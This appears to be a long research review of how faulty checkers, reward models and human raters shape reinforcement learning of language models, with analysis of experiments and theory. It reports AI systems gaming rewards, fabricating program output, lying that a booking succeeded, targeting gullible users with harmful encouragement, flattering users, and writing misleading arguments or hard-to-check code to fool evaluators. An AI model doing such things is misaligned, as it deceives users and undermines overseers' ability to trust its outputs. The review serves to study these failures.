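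Training on a checker's verdicts is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of responses to each question, and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that question.

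### Random errors

A checker's errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is right. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that the checker approves, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is also the difference between the average score of a right response and that of a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to predict how GRPO behaves. In the simplest version of their model, the chance p of a wrong response changes at the rate

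dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is proportional to the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise only slows the fall. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, training makes it worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Its accuracy on other problems was 12.8% before training.

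| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show that the noisier ones would eventually catch up.

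At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that their long-run convergence rates support this, but those rates imply the opposite, since the remaining error should eventually shrink as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. The equation above explains the result better. When most responses are wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives gives almost every response a zero, so σ is small and learning is fast. If every problem started at 12.8% accuracy, learning would initially be about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. Once the policy is right more than half the time, learning is faster with false positives.

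In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the scores of all responses to 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. Training failed when they reversed the scores for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero.

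This result is weaker evidence of learning from noisy verdicts than it seems. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning habits that the model already had. *Spurious Rewards* found that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, but often not those of Llama3 or OLMo2, two other open model families.

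### When noise costs much more

Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that it collapsed at 30% reversals. J was 0.4 in that run, so Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning but not collapse.

Their prediction of an unchanged endpoint also assumes no KL penalty. Noise shrinks the average reward for being right from 1 to J, while the penalty stays the same. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, the final odds of a right response are the reference policy's odds times e^(J/β). If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β = 0.2, the final accuracy is 97% with a perfect checker and 53% at J = 0.3, however long training lasts.

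In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved that GRPO with a fixed penalty also settles at a lower accuracy when the scores are noisy. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points in their experiments, depending on the model. Those runs omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

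The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect a whole group of responses or single ones. Reversing a whole group's scores reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 40% of groups, 60% of the updates point the right way and 40% the opposite way, which leaves a net signal of 20%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with Qwen3 8B on Python problems. Average scores stayed within 1 point of the clean run at reversal rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped sharply at rates of 40% and above. With three to six runs per setting, they could not rule out a loss of nearly 3 points at the 20% rate.

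Reversing the scores of single responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 without noise. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite and did not test single reversals, because they thought these would only slow convergence. One reason for the damage is how GRPO scales advantages. If all eight responses in a group are right and the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.6, although it is no worse than the others. If the whole group were reversed, all eight scores would still be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them.

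In all these experiments, the errors changed each time a question came up, but real checkers usually repeat their mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, which reward the same wrong answer every time. Earlier work had found that a Qwen model learned mathematics almost as well from a key thought to be entirely wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers in that key were right. After they removed those answers, the model trained on the rest scored 8–10 points lower than one trained on a correct key, and no higher than one rewarded for putting its answer in a box.

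The wrong answers came from the same model that was being trained, so it already tended to produce them. Corrections designed for random noise did not help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, one of which needs only the false-negative rate. Zhu and Kang tested that one on an answer key in which half the answers were wrong, and it did about as well as uncorrected GRPO.

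### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones. Systematic errors depend on what a response contains, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They trained each model for 500 steps of 256 responses each. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of the problems right and OLMo got 16.2%. The researchers built one error at a time into a correct checker.

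| Checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Approves answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
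| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, true accuracy lags behind the clean run but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a *collapse*, it falls. The delay category is loose, since it includes a run in which the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random and OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run. The same three patterns appeared with other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

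Youden's J doesn't predict the collapse. The checker approves every right answer and any wrong answer containing "python", so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. Rad and colleagues' model predicts collapse only when J is negative, because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of approval. That assumption fails here, because the checker approves only the wrong answers that contain "python".

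The two words had such different effects because the models used a different method with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, which was mostly correct. Once every answer contained the word, the checker approved everything, so the reward could no longer improve the policy. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, did not run it, and made up its output. Training therefore replaced step-by-step arithmetic with a method that almost never worked.

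### Which triggers do the most harm

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage, according to the correct checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. If one of four responses to a question is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right response and in one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 0.58. A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are right more often than others.

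To test the idea, researchers trained OLMo many times, each time with a checker that approved any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of responses before training. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial share of responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
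| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau, even if they were uncommon at first. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by", which is part of the prompt, learned to repeat the prompt and never answer. Uncommon phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the policy learned to do the sums before it learned to exploit the error.

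A policy cannot exploit an error that it never encounters. A separate Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. The policy also did not exploit the error when the checker approved answers containing "python" only half the time. A wrong answer with the word then received an average reward of 0.5, less than a right answer.

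A checker with a lower initial error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that approved near misses and halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so that it approved errors only above the true value or only below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. When a checker accepts errors on both sides, the true answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming for it is safest. When it accepts errors on only one side, the true answer is at the edge of the range, so aiming slightly toward the accepted side is safer.

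At the other extreme, models can still learn when the error rate is very high. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic, though after a longer delay.

### Occasional access to a correct checker

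Egashira and colleagues also used the correct checker in place of the faulty one at regular intervals. When they did this every 10 steps, most of the runs that would have plateaued were delayed instead. In the "python" case, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the correct checker every 2 steps to prevent it.

The policy usually kept using the trigger. The faulty checker's false-positive rate still climbed to nearly 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then approved every answer and provided no useful training signal, so all the useful learning came from the steps that used the correct checker.

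Over 500 steps, these schedules require about 12,800 and 64,000 correct verdicts. The larger number is close to the size of the Reddit comparison dataset. Correct verdicts are very easy to get when the task is arithmetic, but a developer who had to collect that many from careful experts could probably do without the faulty evaluator.

### False positives that did not spread

Egashira and colleagues designed the errors they studied, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers use. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later project added about a hundred more. Of the programs an untrained model wrote that passed the original tests, 15% failed the added ones.

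Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the added tests. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems scored by the added tests, the policies trained on the original tests did 0.20 points worse. The upper confidence bound on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

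The share of false positives among rewarded programs also barely grew, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B, fell slightly in a DeepSeek model, and did not grow in runs of 800 steps. In an audit of every false positive from the first model, about half of the programs were wrong, and most of the rest had been misclassified because of faults in the added tests.

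The way GRPO compares responses explains much of this result. If a group contains a correct program and a faulty one that both pass, they get the same advantage, so nothing favours the faulty one. All the passing programs were faulty in only about 12% of the groups that had any. The errors also had little in common, so the policy had no general trick to learn. A bug that three particular tests miss is usually useless on the next problem, whereas the word "python" gets a response approved on every problem. Most of the mistakes in the faulty programs were ones that the untrained models already made.

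Zhang could predict which problems would produce the most false rewards by drawing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The problems' ranking in this audit had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training. However, the policies were small and the runs short, and a more capable policy might find weaknesses that many test suites share.

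### The wider evidence

Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

Exploitable errors also occur in evaluators that nobody has sabotaged. One language model used as a judge tended to approve responses that opened as if they were about to reason, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Another judge sometimes approved empty responses, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to write nothing. Judges of this kind usually err by approving wrong answers, whereas programs that match answers to a key usually err by rejecting correct ones.

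The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single run. Some Qwen models were probably trained on the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem in the set that Lv and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

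Researchers had found a similar problem with learned reward models before most of this work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a policy's learned reward and true reward diverge during training. Wolf and colleagues' relabelling experiments, described earlier, continued that line of research. Gupta and Joshi list more recent cases. In one, the only reward came from a model built to score individual reasoning steps, and the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

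Few studies track the evaluator's error rate on the policy's own outputs during training. One that did used the policy's most common answer to each question as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, language models graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, this share did not show a similar rise. But judges who did not use the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, so the list had missed much of what makes an answer good.

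## Evidence that training changes how often people misjudge outputs

To measure ε(π) for people, researchers need tasks whose answers are known but hard for an evaluator to find in the time allowed. They also need people to judge outputs the model produced before and after training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to compare how people judged model outputs from before and after training. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, also had the passage, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.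 They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after training.

The researchers used three training rewards. For question answering, they trained a *task-specific* reward model on people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments and a *general* one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. They meant this to imitate human checking, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

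| Training reward | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs that people approved | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Evaluators approved outputs more often after training, although the models barely improved at either task. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments of their outputs became less accurate than random guessing.

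The approval rates for wrong outputs come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. There were about 100 such questions per setting, so each rate has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, much less than the increases. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. The programming evaluators even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

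The same pool of people judged both sets of outputs blind, so the increase came from what the model wrote, not from a change in the evaluators. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and consistently defended one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

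In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed all the official tests. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that most of the original increase came from flaws in the rewards.

If a developer had measured the programming evaluators before training and assumed that at most 31.3% of their verdicts would ever be wrong, that bound would have been 14 percentage points too low. However, these evaluators did not supply the training data, whose contamination fraction stayed the same throughout. The result is therefore consistent with the offline theorems, but it contradicts the assumption that people's error rate on old outputs will hold for new ones.

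### The missing passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post on the ICLR machine-learning conference blog, reports serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

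The policy also received very little of each passage, because the training code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. A language model compared the full and shortened versions and judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened one had too little text to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

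They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

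Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. But even a hurried reader can catch some false claims by looking at the passage, which these reward models could not do. The policy was exploiting an extreme kind of reward-model error, and the same arguments then misled people too. Theorems that assume the learner can represent the true reward would not apply, because nobody can compute whether an answer is correct from the question and the argument alone.

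The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it doesn't show how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Training can make wrong answers more convincing and still reduce the number that people accept. For example, if people approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, falsely approved answers would fall from 24% of the output to 20%.

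The programming result is the strongest of the three. The correlation between its reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, so the reward resembled real checking. But the result comes from ten people, and training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Zhang's experiment with incomplete tests, described in the previous section, found that false positives barely spread, so a weak set of tests does not always have this effect.

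### Training can make outputs easier to judge

A few months before Wen and colleagues, OpenAI researchers tracked how accurately people judged a model's work as training went on. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to solve school mathematics problems and a small one to predict whether each solution was right. They prompted the large model to play two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for right solutions that the small model predicted were right, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the small model predicted were right. They trained the two models in alternation for several rounds.

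People checking the solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. They had given no feedback during training, so whatever made a solution easy or hard for the small model to check also affected how accurately people checked it. An error rate measured at the start of training would have been too high for the later helpful solutions and too low for the later sneaky ones.

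Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model with a reward only for correct answers. It solved more problems than the helpful model, but people found its solutions hard to check. People can therefore misjudge outputs more often after training even when the reward is never wrong, because the reward doesn't encourage clear explanations. This is less dangerous than rewarding persuasive mistakes, since the model has no incentive to make its wrong solutions look right.

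The sneaky role was an intentional attack that rewarded the model for being wrong. The result shows that training can lead a model to make errors people miss, but not that ordinary RLHF would do so.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

In these experiments, the outputs changed while the evaluators' standards stayed the same. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether the standards could also change, by showing people the same action from learners with different histories.

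Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers rated every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's movements were scripted. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third round.

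| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the forbidden cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable: avoided them by a detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest allowed route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a dog's detour when it improved on the dog's usual behaviour and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour. A dog that takes a detour worth 5 would then receive +3 if its usual behaviour is worth 2 and −3 if its usual behaviour is worth 8. The fit is imperfect, because people punished a dog that repeated its usual detour, when its feedback should have been about zero.

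These ratings make sense as teaching, but they become errors if a learner treats them as a fixed reward. If the first step of the detour deserves a negative rating, at least half of the people training a bad dog gave that step a rating with the wrong sign. A contamination fraction measured at that stage would be far too high once the dog had improved. Evaluator error can therefore depend on the policy and still become rarer during training.

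Comparisons avoid some of this problem, because an evaluator whose standards rise by the same amount for both responses will still prefer the same one. When a response is rated alone, the same rise can turn a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, and chatbots commonly collect feedback this way.

### Learning which users to please

Paid annotators usually judge outputs written for someone else, whereas users judge replies to their own messages, which give the model information about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

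In one scenario, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

In another scenario, simulated users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most disliked encouragement, but 2% approved of it, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

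A fixed contamination fraction would have been correct here but of little use. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users always approve of harmful encouragement and everyone else rejects it. False approvals can never exceed 2% of all ratings, however long training lasts, but the error rate among susceptible users can rise from zero to 100%. A learner that pooled everyone's ratings of the same reply would follow the 98% who reject it, but a learner that can tell users apart gets no correct ratings from the people it is harming.

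Measuring the fraction before training would also have given a figure close to zero, because the original chatbot hardly ever encouraged harmful behaviour and users rarely had the chance to approve of it. The developer would have to ask how many users would approve of such replies if they saw them. Checking after training is also difficult. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the chatbot trained with that percentage scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

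Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into their simulated users, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. They did not use real users, partly because the harmful conversations would have raised ethical problems. They also point out that annotators are harder to target than users. A model that knows nothing about its annotator can gain only from mistakes that annotators make as a group, such as the shared errors discussed earlier.

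Later work has found similar effects when the tactic works on everyone. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping test, the trained model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording. These averages do not show whether the misleading responses earned the higher ratings.

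Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant exaggerated what televisions could do. After training on immediate ratings, their model also did worse than the original on a general test of truthfulness, so an audit of the shopping ratings would have missed part of the harm. In an online study with human participants, models trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

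### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

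The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal and 2 points above it on user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the flattering response scores 0.1 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training divides the odds of flattery by 2.7 in the first case and multiplies them by 7.4 in the second. Neither signal has become less accurate, so measuring the errors in each one beforehand would not reveal the reversal.

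OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect if users' approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

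This episode is weak evidence about what caused the flattery. The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the updated model with one trained without the user ratings, or gives an error rate before and after the update. They also don't show whether a susceptible minority supplied most of the approval or whether users in general liked the flattery.

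It is also unclear how many of the favourable ratings were errors, since that depends on whether the true reward is what users enjoy or what is good for them.

### How persuasive a model can be

Training can exploit people's mistakes only if the model can produce outputs that cause them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show that current models can do this well. In experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations, mostly about British political issues.

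The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3% of the available sum, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers.

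The AI systems' advantage came largely from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

People could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with people's ratings of whether the persuader had lied or made things up. A linear prediction of one from the other would explain about 0.25% of the variation, so a developer who used such ratings to penalise false claims would get almost no useful signal.

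The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are evidence that models can persuade people, but not that training changes how often people misjudge outputs. The researchers instructed the models to persuade and did not train them on the participants' reactions. Most of the experiments measured political opinions, which have no answer key, so they cannot measure the misjudgment rate ε(π) before or after training, or test whether a fixed fraction would have predicted it.

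When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Developers who collect training ratings at the end of a conversation therefore get them when the model's influence is close to its strongest.

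## Guarantees that let errors depend on the context or the policy

If evaluators' error rates can change during training, a guarantee cannot rely on a fixed corrupted share ε. Theorists have instead assumed that errors occur only on certain prompts, that there is a limit on how often errors are huge, that errors are small on average, or that the error on every comparison is bounded. They have also modeled how the data respond to the policy.

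### Errors confined to certain prompts

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) assumes that feedback is biased on a fixed share α of prompts, the hard ones. In each round, the learner sees a random prompt and may ask for a comparison of two answers. On hard prompts, labels favour one answer with probability ½ + b. On all other prompts, labels are equally likely to favour either answer.

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in which answer is better on the hard prompts. Labels on those prompts favour the better answer with probability ½ + b in the first world and ½ − b in the second. Let γ be the reward a learner loses by following the best policy for the wrong world. After n rounds, any learner's suboptimality gap in at least one world is at least

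(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4b · artanh(2b)

κ is meant to measure how much evidence one label on a hard prompt gives about which world is real. Only about nα rounds provide this evidence, so the chance of picking the wrong world cannot fall faster than this exponential. With α = 5% and b = 0.1, κ is 0.081, and the bound is about 17% of γ after 100 rounds and 0.4% of γ after 1,000.

Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the hard prompts. The learner asks only about those and follows the majority of the labels. It needs ln(γ/η)/(2αb²) rounds on average to bring the gap down to η. For a gap of 1% of γ, that is about 4,600 rounds, while the lower bound without a flag is 794. Both numbers grow roughly as 1/(αb²), so the flag does not reduce the number of rounds exponentially. It does reduce the number of labels, because the learner asks about only 230 of the 4,600 prompts. If the flag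 catches only half of the hard prompts, the number of rounds doubles.

A more serious problem with the remedy is that the proof treats the learner as if it could see whether each label favours the *better* answer, when it sees only which answer the label favours. Suppose A is better in the first world and wins 60% of the labels. In the second world B is better, but labels favour the better answer only 40% of the time, so A again wins 60%. The data are identical, so no number of flagged labels can separate the two worlds. The exponential bound is still true but far too optimistic. If choosing the wrong answer incurs a loss of γ in either world, every learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however long it trains.

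The oracle result holds if labels favour the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds, but then the evaluators are noisy rather than biased. With biased evaluators, the learner also needs some trusted judgments on the flagged prompts. In the two-world model, one trusted judgment would be enough because it reveals the direction of the bias everywhere. Real evaluators may favour the better answer on some hard prompts and the worse answer on others, so the learner may need more than one.

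Gaikwad suggests building a flag from disagreement between two reward models, or from a reward model's errors on an audited set. Disagreement misses mistakes that both models share, and an audit needs trusted judgments. The guarantee also assumes that the hard set is fixed and that prompts arrive at random. Under these assumptions, training cannot make hard prompts more common. The working paper describes simulations but reports no results from them.

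### Errors that are rarely very large

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restrict the size of errors instead of their location. They write the score as the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r + X, and ask how often the reference policy produces very large values of X. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Normally distributed errors have light tails, and errors that follow a power law have heavy ones.

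Suppose a response from the reference policy has an error above t with probability 1/t³, for every t ≥ 1. A new policy can make responses with errors above some threshold t more common and all others slightly less common. The responses above the threshold have an average error of 1.5t, which gives the following results.

| Threshold t | Share above t before | Share above t after | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
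|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | One in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 100 million | One in 10²⁴ | 0.001% | 1,500 | 0.0004 |

The gain in score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, so no KL penalty is strong enough to rule it out. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference can barely change the average true reward, so users gain almost nothing from the higher score.

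Such gains require much more divergence when the errors are light-tailed. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of d can raise the average error by at most √(2d). A divergence of 0.0024 can then raise it by at most about 0.07, and raising it by 15 requires a divergence of at least 112.5.

Loosening the penalty can be safe when the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(X/β). Because r and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of r, and the policy earns as much true reward as it would with a perfect score at the same β. If r and X are normal with variances of 1 and 4, then at β = 0.5 the average score rises by 10. Error accounts for 8 of those points and true reward for 2, and the gain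 in true reward grows without limit as β falls.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it is not enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If a system keeps only responses that score above a threshold, then as the threshold rises, nearly all the responses it keeps have true rewards between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of these responses approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, the top of that range, but their point stands because the true reward stops improving.

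To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit. A policy that gave the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the chatbot and raise the average score by only about 0.03.

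These tests measure the tail of the score, which is only weak evidence about the tail of the error, and a sample of 16,000 responses will usually miss rare exploits. A false positive that the reference policy produces once in 100,000 responses has a 15% chance of appearing in the sample. If that response scores one point above all others, training at β = 0.1 raises its share of responses to 18%.

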